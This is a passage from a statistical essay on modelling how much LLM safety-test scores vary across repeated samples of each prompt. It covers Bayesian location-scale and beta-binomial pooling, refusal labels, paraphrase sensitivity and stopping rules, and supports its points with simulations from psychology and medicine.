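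Splitting the method into two steps, by drawing plausible standard deviations from the scores alone and then running the regression on each draw, would bring the attenuation back. Each draw would add noise unrelated to $Y$, so the slope would again come out as the true slope times the reliability. The one-step method avoids this because the factor $p(Y_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i)$ makes each draw depend on the outcome as well. If the slope is positive and a prompt failed often under the new conditions, its plausible standard deviations shift upwards.

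The one-step estimate of a prompt's variability already uses that prompt's outcome, so it is not a forecast of the outcome. To make forecasts, an evaluator would learn the slope from prompts with known outcomes, then apply it to new prompts using only their scores.

### The simulation

Wiley and colleagues simulated data for 80 or 250 people with 5 or 14 measurements each. The true effect of variability was either small (0.2) or large (0.5), roughly equivalent to correlations of those sizes. People's true standard deviations averaged 4 in every condition, and their spread across people was 2 in the "low" conditions and 4 in the "high" ones. Wiley and colleagues generated 500 data sets for each of the 16 combinations. For comparison, they also used each person's raw standard deviation and raw mean as predictors in an ordinary regression.

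The table shows the results for the small effect. *Bias* is the average error in the slope, as a percentage of the true slope. *Coverage* is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true slope, and should be 95%. *Power* is the share of intervals that exclude zero. The first number in each pair is for the raw standard deviation, and the second is for the Bayesian model.

| Spread | People | Measurements | Bias | Coverage | Power | Bayesian runs that converged |
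|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 5 | −33% / +16% | 91% / 96% | 0.26 / 0.29 | 48% |
| Low | 80 | 14 | −19% / −3% | 93% / 95% | 0.35 / 0.36 | 99% |
| Low | 250 | 5 | −36% / +2% | 71% / 95% | 0.69 / 0.73 | 91% |
| Low | 250 | 14 | −17% / −2% | 89% / 94% | 0.82 / 0.83 | 100% |
| High | 80 | 5 | −13% / +5% | 94% / 95% | 0.35 / 0.39 | 98% |
| High | 80 | 14 | −3% / +2% | 94% / 95% | 0.38 / 0.39 | 99% |
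| High | 250 | 5 | −11% / +5% | 93% / 96% | 0.83 / 0.85 | 96% |
| High | 250 | 14 | −4% / +1% | 94% / 95% | 0.87 / 0.88 | 92% |

The Bayesian model had its largest advantage over the raw standard deviation with 250 people, five measurements and low spread. In that condition, using raw standard deviations underestimated the effect by 36%, while the Bayesian model overestimated it by 2%. Attenuation explains the underestimate, since the earlier formula, adapted from variances to standard deviations, predicts a loss of 36% with five measurements and 15% with fourteen. When the true effect was large, only 9% of the raw method's intervals in this condition contained the true slope, compared with 95% of the Bayesian model's.

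The gain in power was much smaller. In the same condition with the small effect, the Bayesian model raised power from 0.69 to 0.73. An analyst who knew every person's true standard deviation and mean would have had power of about 0.88, so the model recovered only about a fifth of the power lost to noise. Taking 14 measurements instead of five raised the raw method's power to 0.82. When the true effect was large, both methods had power of at least 0.96 in every condition.

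With 80 people, five measurements and low spread, fewer than half of the Bayesian runs converged. A run *converges* when several chains of draws, started from different random seeds, settle on the same distribution. The Bayesian model's bias, coverage and power describe only the runs that converged, while the raw method's figures describe all 500 data sets. The failures were probably not random, because when people's raw standard deviations happen to look alike, the data contain little information about $a$ and $b$ and the chains are less likely to converge. A researcher with a single real data set could let the chains run longer, so the failure rate partly reflects the simulation's settings.

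### Whether five measurements are enough

Wiley and colleagues describe their model as reliable with as few as five repeated measures. The simulation supports this for estimating the size of the effect if there are 250 people or if people differ greatly in variability. It doesn't support it for 80 people who differ little in variability. Fewer than half of the runs worked in that case, and in those the model overstated a small effect by 16%. Even when the model estimates the effect accurately, it may not measure any one person's variability well.

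The "low" spread also makes the test fairly easy. It puts the standard deviation of the true variances slightly above their mean, as in the bottom row of the earlier reliability table, the easiest of the three cases there. If prompts differ less than this in variability, five samples would do worse than in the simulation.

The means in the simulation, however, were unusually hard to measure. People's true means had a standard deviation of only 1, while each person's scores typically varied by about 4 points. The average of five measurements therefore had a reliability of only about 0.2 in the low-spread conditions, and the raw method underestimated the mean's effect on the outcome by about 80%. The Bayesian model overstated that effect by 18% to 23% with 250 people and by more than 75% with 80. Prompts in a safety test usually differ far more in their means, so an evaluator should have less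 trouble estimating the mean's effect.

Attenuation harms forecasts less than one would expect from the bias figures. If every prompt, old and new, has five samples, a regression on the raw standard deviations gives the best straight-line forecast possible from them. Its shallow slope is appropriate because five samples give only a rough estimate of a prompt's variability. The Bayesian correction matters when the evaluator wants to know the true size of the effect, or when the new prompts have a different number of samples from the old ones.

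### The sleep data

Wiley and colleagues' study of 140 adolescents had an average of 13 nights of data per person. The adolescents averaged about 9 hours in bed, with a typical night-to-night standard deviation of 1.4 hours. Each additional hour of standard deviation was associated with sleep-quality scores 2.06 points worse (95% interval 0.68 to 3.43), and each additional hour of average time in bed with scores 1.13 points worse. The standard deviations differed less between people than in the simulation, with an estimated spread of 30% of the average, compared with 50% in the low-spread conditions. With five nights instead of 13, using raw standard deviations would have underestimated the effect by about 60%. The paper didn't test the Bayesian model on data where people's standard deviations were this similar.

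### Other tests of pooling

A larger simulation gave similar results for bias and power. Barrett, Huille and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the association between blood pressure variability and cardiovascular disease*, simulated 1,500 people, about 20% of whom had a heart attack or similar event within 20 years. They generated 1,000 data sets for each condition and set the true effect of variability on the logarithm of the risk to 0.050. The table shows their results for four blood pressure readings per person. The last column is the average estimate divided by the standard deviation of the estimates across the data sets, so a higher number means the effect is easier to detect.

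| Method | Average estimate | Coverage | Estimate divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviations known | 0.050 | 94% | 4.3 |
| Raw standard deviations | 0.028 | 31% | 3.0 |
| Pooled, two steps | 0.051 | 93% | 2.9 |
| Pooled, one step | 0.050 | 94% | 2.7 |

Pooling removed almost all of the bias but made the effect no easier to detect, because the estimates became more scattered as they grew. Even with ten readings, the raw method underestimated the effect by 22%.

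Barrett and colleagues then analysed data from 10,019 real people with three or four readings each and saw the same pattern. The raw method gave an effect of 0.017 with a standard error of 0.005. The pooled two-step method gave an effect three times as large, 0.053, but with a standard error of 0.021. Reporting only the raw figure would have seriously understated the importance of variability, but would have provided slightly stronger evidence that it mattered at all.

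The two pooled methods in the table allow for a correlation between a person's average and variability, but the Wiley model does not. In real blood pressure data, people with higher averages also vary more. When Barrett and colleagues left this correlation out of the two-step model, the model overstated the effect of the average by 14% and the effect of variability by 6%. The estimates also became less scattered, so the simpler model looks more precise than it should.

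Wiley and colleagues generated means and standard deviations independently, which is the easiest case for separating their effects. For prompts, however, the judge's scale makes variability rise and then fall as the mean increases, which a single correlation can't describe. An evaluator would need to let the typical $\sigma_i$ follow a curve that depends on $\mu_i$, and no simulation described here tests such a model with five samples per unit.

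### When two steps are enough

The results for four blood pressure readings suggest that two steps work about as well as one if the first step pools the variances. Two steps did less well in a test with much stronger effects. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Variance as a predictor of health outcomes*) simulated two hormones in 1,000 people, with 6 to 15 measurements each, and used the variance of each hormone to predict a later outcome. They compared their one-step model with three two-step methods.

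Using raw variances as predictors gave slopes that were off by 19% for one hormone and 31% for the other, and the intervals contained the true slopes in 17% and 0% of the data sets. Pooling the means but not the variances in a first step did no better. Pooling both in the first step nearly eliminated the bias, but the intervals still contained the true slopes in only 76% and 88.5% of the data sets. With the one-step model, they contained the true slopes in 94% and 98%.

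The strength of the effects probably explains why these results differ from those for blood pressure. A two-step regression ignores the remaining error in each person's estimated variance. This error adds noise to the outcome in proportion to the slope, and adds more for people whose variances are poorly measured. If the slope is small, the extra noise hardly matters. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the variances had large effects and the outcome had little other noise.

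Other tests mostly favour one-step models. Yu and colleagues designed a model for heart-rate records, which can contain thousands of readings per person. In their simulations, the one-step version performed well at every level of measurement error, while the two-step version got worse as error increased. *Using Subject-Level Variability to Predict Time-Varying Outcomes* (2023) extended the comparison to repeatedly measured outcomes and found that neither of its two-step alternatives consistently recovered the effect of variability.

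Two-step methods can also overstate an effect. In *Joint modelling of time-dependent biomarker variability and time-to-event outcomes*, Oppong, Rizopoulos and colleagues (2026) first fit a model that assumes equal variability for everyone, then use the absolute deviation of each measurement from the fitted line as a rough measure of variability at that moment. In simulations with 500 people and up to 13 measurements each, the average estimate was 0.10 for a true effect of 0.07, and 0.16 for a true effect of 0.10, with coverage of 86% in the second case. Part of the excess may come from the choice of measure. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is only 80% of the standard deviation, so a coefficient per unit of deviation would be 25% larger.

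The main advantage of the two-step method is speed. On real data from 680 brain cancer patients, the method of Oppong and colleagues took 8.6 minutes, compared with more than 3.6 hours for the one-step software from *A Location-Scale Joint Model* (2025). Barrett and colleagues report 4 to 10 minutes for two steps and 17 to 20 hours for one. An evaluator could reasonably use two steps with pooled variances for a first look at many models and settings, then run the one-step model on important comparisons.

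In a second set of blood pressure simulations, each person's readings ended at the first heart attack or similar event. With four planned readings, the two-step estimate then fell from 0.051 to 0.039, while the one-step estimate stayed at 0.049. An evaluator who stops sampling a prompt after its first serious failure would create a similar problem, because the number of samples would depend on how dangerous the prompt is. Fixing the number of samples in advance avoids this problem.

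### Using several judges

None of these models separates a prompt's real variability from the judge's inconsistency. *A Structural Equation Modeling Approach for Modeling Variability as a Latent Variable* (Feng and Hancock, 2022) offers a way to do so by treating each observed score as an imperfect measure of a quantity that can't be observed directly, such as a person's true mood on a given day. If the person answers several questions each day, the model can estimate how much their true mood varies and how much their answers vary around it. The variability of the true mood can then serve as an outcome, a predictor, or an intermediate step between two other variables.

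For prompts, several judges could score each response, and the model would estimate how much the harmfulness reflected in all their scores varies between responses. This would remove inconsistency specific to one judge, but not errors that all the judges share. Feng and Hancock demonstrate the method on four datasets but do not directly test it with five samples.

### What changes with hundreds of prompts

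A safety test can easily have more prompts than these psychological studies had people; Larsen's had 876. In the simulation by Wiley and colleagues, with five measurements per person and low spread, increasing the number of people from 80 to 250 cut the Bayesian model's bias from 16% to 2% and raised the share of runs that converged from 48% to 91%. Using 876 prompts would probably improve both further, because the group values could be estimated more precisely.

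Power would also cease to be a problem for effects of this size. If the prompts were independent and differed as much as in the low-spread condition, five samples each would detect an effect of 0.2 more than 99% of the time, even with raw standard deviations. The smallest effect with 80% power would be about 0.12. (Many test sets contain several versions of the same request, which makes the effective number of prompts smaller.)

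With more prompts, the raw method's intervals would contain the true effect less often, because they would narrow around an estimate that was still biased by about 36%. Coverage for the small effect fell from 91% with 80 people to 71% with 250, and by the same arithmetic it would be only about 27% with 876 prompts. A large test set therefore makes pooling more valuable for estimating the size of an effect, though less necessary for detecting one.

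Before estimating the effect of variability, an evaluator should check that the prompts differ in variability at all. Walters (2015), in *Mixed-Effects Location-Scale Models for Conditionally Normally Distributed Repeated-Measures Data*, simulated studies that tried to explain why some people vary more than others. Studies that failed to detect differences in variability had almost no chance of finding what explained them. More people and more measurements both made the differences easier to detect. Variability was the outcome in these simulations, but the same check makes sense when it is the predictor.

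Wiley and colleagues generated their data from the same normal and gamma distributions that the model assumes, and they say that its robustness to other distributions remains untested. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the bias caused by a wrong assumption. A modest bias may matter little with 80 people, when the interval is wide, but with thousands of prompts the same bias could leave the true value outside a narrow interval.

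### Prompts with identical scores

One violation would break the model outright. Suppose that all five samples of a prompt score exactly 3, as the steady request's did. Under a normal distribution, the probability density of five identical scores has no upper limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero. After averaging over the possible means, it rises in proportion to $1/\sigma_i^4$. The gamma prior near zero is proportional to $\sigma_i^{a-1}$, so

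$$p(\sigma_i \mid x) \propto \sigma_i^{a-5} \quad \text{near zero}.$$

If $a$ is 4 or less, the area under this curve is infinite and the posterior distribution doesn't exist. The simulated conditions had $a = 4$ for low spread and $a = 1$ for high spread, so a single prompt with identical scores would have caused the failure in either. This never happened in the simulations because random draws from a continuous distribution are never exactly equal. Whole-number scores are often equal, however. Taking more samples doesn't help if they are all identical too, because with $n$ identical scores the failure occurs for any $a$ up to $n-1$.

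An evaluator can fix the model by treating each score as a rounded number, so that a score of 3 means the underlying value lies between 2.5 and 3.5. Five 3s then have a probability of at most 1, so they count as evidence of low variability without forcing the estimate to zero. The evaluator can also treat the scores as ordered categories. Hedeker, Demirtas and Mermelstein extended their location-scale model to such data in 2009, though with variability as the outcome rather than the predictor.

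## Why refuse-or-comply scores need a different model

Many safety tests record only whether the model refused a harmful request or complied with it. Suppose the judge scores a compliance, which counts as a failure, as 1 and a refusal as 0. If a prompt fails with probability $p$, its scores have a mean of $p$. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the squared scores also have a mean of $p$, and the variance is

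$$p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The mean therefore determines the variance. Every prompt that fails 10% of the time at a given setting has a variance of 0.09. When the scores are yes or no, two requests cannot have the same mean and different variances, as those in the opening example do.

This undermines the regression that uses variability as a predictor. If the evaluator enters both the mean and the variance, the predicted outcome is

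$$\beta_0 + \alpha_1\,p(1-p) + \alpha_2\,p = \beta_0 + (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,p - \alpha_1 p^2,$$

so the variance only adds a squared term in the mean. A positive $\alpha_1$ says that failure rates at the new setting rise less and less steeply as failure rates at the old setting rise. That may be true and worth knowing, but it is a fact about failure rates. Using the standard deviation instead gives a differently shaped curve in $p$ and no new information.

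When failures are rare, the relationship between the variance and the mean is nearly a straight line. If every prompt fails less than 10% of the time, the variance $p(1-p)$ is always within 10% of the mean $p$. If the evaluator leaves the mean out of the regression, the variance acts as a proxy for it.

### Estimating the variance from five labels

With $x$ failures in five samples, the raw variance is $x(5-x)/20$, which can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.3. One failure and four failures both give 0.2, so the raw variance doesn't show whether a prompt usually gets a refusal or usually gets compliance.

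The *beta-binomial model* is the usual way to pool such counts. It assumes that failure probabilities differ across prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The average failure probability is $a/(a+b)$. After $x$ failures in $n$ samples, the distribution for that prompt is another beta distribution, with parameters $A = a+x$ and $B = b+n-x$. Its average value of $p$ is $A/(A+B)$, and its average value of $p^2$ is $A(A+1)/((A+B)(A+B+1))$. Subtracting gives the pooled estimate of the variance:

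$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)\mid x] = \frac{(a+x)(b+n-x)}{(a+b+n)(a+b+n+1)}.$$

If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.8$, the test's prompts fail 10% of the time on average, but most almost never fail and a few fail often. With five samples per prompt, the results are as follows.

| Failures in five samples | Share of prompts | Pooled failure rate | Raw variance | Pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.024 |
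| 1 | 13% | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.46 | 0.3 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.167 |

As with graded scores, pooling removes the false certainty of a zero variance, but here it also changes how prompts rank by variance. Prompts with five refusals and prompts with five failures both have a raw variance of 0, but the pooled variance is seven times as large for those with five failures. Failures are rare in this test, so five failures are more likely than five refusals to be partly luck. The pooled variance still depends only on the failure count.

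The raw variance is also a noisier measure than the raw failure rate. In this example, its reliability with five samples is 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the failure rate. Across prompts, the true variance and the true failure rate correlate at 0.86.

A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of showing no failures in five samples ($0.9^5$). An evaluator would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In a 1,000-prompt test like the one above, about 741 prompts would show no failures, and about 65 of those would have a true failure rate above 10%. The model gives all 741 the same estimate, so it can predict roughly how many of them have a rate above 10%, but not which ones.

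Real tests can be at least this lopsided. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, compared with 75% in the example. Refusals may behave differently from code, and the temperature was only 0.3, which makes answers more consistent. When Zhou and colleagues fitted beta-binomial models, both parameters were far below 1, which means that pass rates clustered near 0 and 1, and they warn that the fit is sensitive there. A single run per problem can't separate the average of $p(1-p)$ from the differences between problems, so they recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem.

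### Three labels and graded scores

Adding a third label, for partial compliance, makes it possible to measure variability separately. The three probabilities must sum to 1, so two of them are free, which is enough to determine both a location and a scale.

An *ordinal location-scale model* does this by assuming that each response has an unobserved degree of compliance, which follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Two thresholds divide this hidden scale into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. With thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

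$$P(\text{refuse}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_1-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad P(\text{refuse or partial}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_2-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points that correspond to the two probabilities. Then $\sigma_i = (\theta_2-\theta_1)/(z_2-z_1)$ and $\mu_i = \theta_1 - \sigma_i z_1$.

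Suppose one request gets 76% refusals, 23% partial answers and 1% full compliance, and another gets 85%, 5% and 10%. If we score these outcomes 0, 1 and 2, both requests average 0.25, even though the second gets full compliance ten times as often. With thresholds at 0 and 1, the statistical model gives the first request a scale of 0.62 and the second a scale of 4.1.

With two labels, there is a single threshold, and the data determine only the ratio $(\theta_1-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$. If the threshold is zero, doubling both $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ leaves every probability unchanged.

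The thresholds have to be the same for every prompt. With three labels, giving each prompt its own thresholds would leave four unknowns per prompt and only two free probabilities to estimate them from. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019), a guide to software for questionnaire data, tests a similar assumption by comparing a model in which all questions share the same threshold spacing with one in which each question has its own. An evaluator could run the same comparison on prompts with more than three labels, but not with three. A judge who calls background chemistry "partial" for a question about explosives but calls background reading a "refusal" for a question about fraud would then make the two prompts appear to differ in variability. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), which analyses ratings from people who worked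 with an artificial agent, fixes the outermost thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5 to align the hidden scale with the original five-point one.

Five samples are rarely enough to estimate a prompt's scale from that prompt alone, because the estimate requires each of the three labels to appear at least once. This would happen 3% of the time for the first request and 8% for the second. Nearly all the information about a prompt's scale would therefore come from other prompts or from features of the prompt.

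Statisticians have mostly used measured features to model the scale. *A hybrid approach for the analysis of complex categorical data structures* credits McCullagh with the original proposal, and *Tree-Structured Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression* (2019) writes the scale as $\sigma_i = \exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol{\gamma})$, where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a list of features. Both papers warn that leaving the scale out can give misleading results about the mean. *Variable Selection in Mixed‐Effects Location‐Scale and Location‐Shift Models* (Berger and Iannario, 2026) extends such models to clustered responses and selects the relevant features automatically. An evaluator could treat prompts as the clusters and use this method to learn which topics or phrasings go with erratic answers. Using each prompt's own scale to predict something else would need a further step.

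A score from 0 to 10 has ten free probabilities, which is enough for the full model with a separate mean and variability. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) handles graded scores without a hidden scale. It starts from a Dirichlet prior (the extension of the beta distribution to more than two outcomes), estimates the probability of each category for each prompt, and then computes the average using weights the evaluator chooses. The method is designed for averages, but the same probabilities would also give a variance for each prompt.

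### When yes-or-no labels can reveal extra variation

Suppose two requests each fail 20% of the time across users' wordings. Every wording of request A fails 20% of the time, while one in five wordings of request B always fails and the rest never do. If the evaluator takes one sample of each wording, the two requests look identical, with a failure rate of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. If the evaluator takes five samples of each of five wordings, request A will produce failures scattered across the wordings, while request B will typically produce failure counts like 5, 0, 0, 0, 0.

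The general formula shows why the repeats matter. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average failure rate over the wordings, and let $\rho$ be the share of a single label's variance that comes from differences between wordings. The number of failures in $n$ samples of a randomly chosen wording has variance

$$n\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

With $n=1$, the bracketed term equals 1 for every value of $\rho$, so the data contain no information about $\rho$. With $n=5$, the variance is 0.8 for request A and 4 for request B.

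An evaluator with several samples of several paraphrases can therefore fit a true location-scale model to yes-or-no labels:

$$x_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu_i, \sigma_i).$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the number of failures for paraphrase $j$ of request $i$. Two requests with the same average can have different values of $\sigma_i$, which measures sensitivity to wording rather than randomness between samples. System prompts or other settings could replace paraphrases. $\sigma_i$ may be the better predictor of failures under new conditions, since it measures how much the behaviour changes when conditions change. But it is no easier to measure, because five paraphrases provide only four degrees of freedom for $\sigma_i$, and extra samples of the same five reduce only the noise in each $p_{ij}$.

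Existing data sets often lack one of the two levels. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts and recorded one answer to each at temperature zero. With one label per wording, the variance across paraphrases is again a function of the share refused. Anonto and colleagues got more information by comparing each refused prompt with the most similar accepted ones, using the model's token probabilities and other internal signals. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for serious inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. (The underlying index averaged 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen, so the choice of threshold exaggerates the contrast.)

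Extra variation also appears in capability evaluations. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, starts from a Rasch model, which predicts each success rate from the AI model's overall ability and the task's overall difficulty, and adds a beta-binomial parameter for variation that these two don't explain. This markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and on Toolathlon, a test of AI agents. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, reports that the same addition improved predictions of held-out results by 155 units of log probability, with a standard error of 21.

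These results don't show that some tasks are more erratic than others. The extra parameter measures how far success rates differ from what ability and difficulty predict. Repeated runs of one system on one task share a success rate $p$, so their variance is still $p(1-p)$. Both models also use a single extra parameter for the whole data set, so they don't measure each task separately.

Yes-or-no labels also mix the judge's errors with the model's randomness, as Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. If a model always refuses but the judge mislabels 4% of refusals as compliance, the recorded failure rate is 4%, with a variance of 0.038. Rescoring responses helps only if the judge doesn't make the same errors each time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore includes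 a parameter for the correlation between a language model's repeated labels of the same item.

### What evaluators' hierarchical models pool

Several research groups now fit hierarchical models to AI evaluations, and these models mostly pool success rates. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) divides the variance of a benchmark score into the same two parts as Miller does, for right-or-wrong answers. If the prompts' success probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average within-prompt variance is $\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2$, so it depends only on the distribution of those probabilities. In the beta-binomial example, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.03$, so the average within-prompt variance is 0.06. With five samples per prompt, the within-prompt part accounts for 29% of the variance of the score.

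Zhang and colleagues took 50 samples per prompt from four models on four benchmarks. Each prompt's success rate could fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rates were spread widely across that range on the three benchmarks that demanded more reasoning or careful instruction-following, but were concentrated closer to 0 and 1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues also used the content of the answers, which right-or-wrong labels discard. A model that almost always gets a problem wrong has a label variance near zero whether it repeats one wrong answer or gives many different ones. They measured how much the answers agreed and selected 18 GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 70B nearly always got wrong with fairly consistent answers. On inspection, 44% of them were mislabelled or ambiguous. The sample is tiny and has no comparison group, but it shows how the spread of answers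 can provide a second measure that can't be computed from the labels.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides general software from the UK AI Security Institute for pooling success rates across subject areas, benchmarks and items. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding tasks and 84% of 6,768 reasoning tasks right. A plain average over all the tasks would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is instead midway between the two areas. The model's scale parameter describes how much success rates differ between areas. The analysis used only the first answer to each task. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with simpler methods and says that even the simpler methods remain largely absent from practice.

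Pooling can also hide the variation an evaluator wants to measure. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group attack prompts with similar meanings and assign each group a single success probability. On four sets of attacks with 25 samples per prompt, this reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. They also found that standard methods can overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. But assuming one success rate per group rules out the differences between paraphrases that $\sigma_i$ would measure. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption in later work.

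The software in *Knowing When to Stop* comes closest to a location-scale model. For ordered scores, it gives each prompt its own location but not its own scale, and all prompts share the same thresholds. For continuous scores, it gives each prompt its own precision, which falls as variability rises. However, the model uses only each prompt's average score, not the spread of scores around it, and the software's designer fixed in advance how much precision can differ between prompts. The model therefore allows variability to differ between prompts but does not measure it.

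These models can be difficult to fit. The paper simulated yes-or-no data from a beta-binomial process and fit two models to it, the beta-binomial itself and one with a bell curve for the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. For average success rates from 10% to 90%, the two had equal errors, but the beta-binomial produced at least 120 times as many warnings that the Markov chain had gone astray. Both models' 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. The software also keeps every prompt's success probability above 0.25%, so it can't represent a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

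### Stopping early on prompts that look consistent

Evaluators can save money by ending a test once the average score is precise enough, but this leaves little data on variability. *Knowing When to Stop* planned ten answers to each of about 200 prompts and recorded when its rule would have ended each run. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, the rule stopped after 318 of 2,000 answers, or 1.6 per problem. In three runs with continuous scores, it stopped after 54, 100 and 142 answers. The averages were accurate, but each prompt in these runs had at most one answer, too few to compute a variance.

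Deciding separately for each prompt when to stop sampling creates a different problem. Suppose an evaluator samples each prompt five times, stops if all five responses are refusals, and otherwise continues to 20. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of stopping at five samples with a recorded failure rate of zero. Averaged over many repetitions, its recorded failure rate is 5.6% and its raw variance is 0.049 instead of 0.09. The rule makes prompts whose first few responses agree look more consistent than they are.

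A beta-binomial model fitted to all the prompts avoids this bias because its estimates depend on the labels, not on why sampling stopped. Kher and colleagues rely on this property to choose which prompt to sample next during a test. Their method starts with a beta distribution for each prompt and picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce uncertainty about a chosen summary, such as the number of prompts above some success rate. It needed 43% to 44% fewer answers on two tests of AI agents. On 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, it gained little over equal sampling because the model behaved almost identically on nearly all of them.

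Rare failures call for a stricter stopping rule, and whether one applies can depend on which outcome the evaluator codes as success. The rule in *Knowing When to Stop* becomes stricter when the estimated success rate is below 1%, to avoid missing rare successes on dangerous tasks, but not when it is above 99%. If a safety evaluator codes refusal as success, the stricter rule won't apply to a model that refuses 99.5% of the time. Coding compliance as success instead puts the rate at 0.5%, where the stricter rule does apply.

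The default cutoff of 1% may still be too low. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, the ordinary rule stopped after 120 answers with an estimate of 2.7%, while the stricter rule continued to 910 answers and reached 0.8%. But that simulation applied the stricter rule to any estimate below 10%, and with the default cutoff, an estimate of 2.7% would apparently not have triggered it. The cutoff also applies to the average for a group of prompts, so the stricter rule might not protect a few prompts that fail half the time if their group averages 3%.

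In the earlier example, 65 prompts fail more than 10% of the time but showed no failure in five samples, and no stopping rule or prior can identify them. Taking 24 more samples of each of the 741 apparently safe prompts would reveal a failure in at least 92% of the 65 on average, but would require nearly 18,000 samples.

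## Evidence from repeated measurements of people

Variability can work as a predictor only if it differs between units. Williams, Martin and Rast (2021), in *Putting the individual into reliability*, tested whether it differs between people, using reaction times from 47 participants in two laboratory tasks. In one task, people pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while symbols above and below it sometimes pointed the other way. In the other, they pressed a key for the colour of a printed word that sometimes named a different colour. Each task had three conditions with 240 trials per person, far more than the five samples an evaluator might take of a prompt.

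The test adds a switch to a location-scale model. In simplified form, person $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, where

$$\log\sigma_i^2 = \eta + \delta\,\tau z_i .$$

$z_i$ is the person's position on a standard bell curve, $\tau$ is how widely people's variances differ, and $\delta$ is a switch that equals 0 or 1, with 0 giving everyone the same variance. Williams and colleagues gave the two values equal prior probability and let the Markov chain flip the switch as it drew plausible values. The share of draws with $\delta = 0$ is the probability that everyone has the same variance. An ordinary location-scale model can't supply that probability, because its estimate of $\tau$ is above zero even when everyone's variance is the same.

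In all six combinations of task and condition, the estimated probability that everyone had the same variance was zero. In the arrow task with matching symbols, the standard deviation of reaction times ranged from 0.05 seconds for the steadiest person to 0.25 seconds for the most erratic, so their variances differed by a factor of more than 20.

Williams and colleagues then used a separate switch for each person to count how many had the average variance. They classified a person as matching or departing from the average only if the odds were at least three to one. By this standard, about half the participants departed from the average, very few matched it, and the rest were undecided. In the arrow task with matching symbols, most people still departed from the average when the analysis started from an 80% probability that each person matched it.

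Five trials per person would have measured these differences much less reliably. If the logarithms of people's variances follow a bell curve, a 25-fold range among 47 people implies that the variances have a standard deviation of about 0.8 times their mean. By the earlier reliability formula, 240 trials then give a reliability of 0.98 and five trials give about 0.45. Williams and colleagues note that having many people helps to show whether variances differ, while having many measurements of each person helps to show who departs from the average. A safety test with hundreds of prompts and five samples of each is therefore better suited to showing whether variances differ across prompts than to showing which prompts depart from the average.

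### Neuroticism and the bottom of the scale

Most of these reaction times were far from any limit, but ratings of emotion are often at the end of the scale. This caused a long dispute about neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to anger, anxiety and sadness. Psychologists had generally found that neurotic people's negative emotions are stronger and fluctuate more.

Kalokerinos, Murphy and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroticism may not reflect emotional variability*, argued that neuroticism might be linked to more variable negative emotion only because it is linked to a higher average. People low in neuroticism report little negative emotion, and someone who nearly always picks the lowest rating has almost no room to vary. The paper pooled 11 studies with 1,205 participants and 83,411 observations, or about 69 per person. Neuroticism correlated at 0.28 with the raw standard deviation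 of negative emotion. After a correction for the mean, the correlation fell to 0.05 and was not statistically significant.

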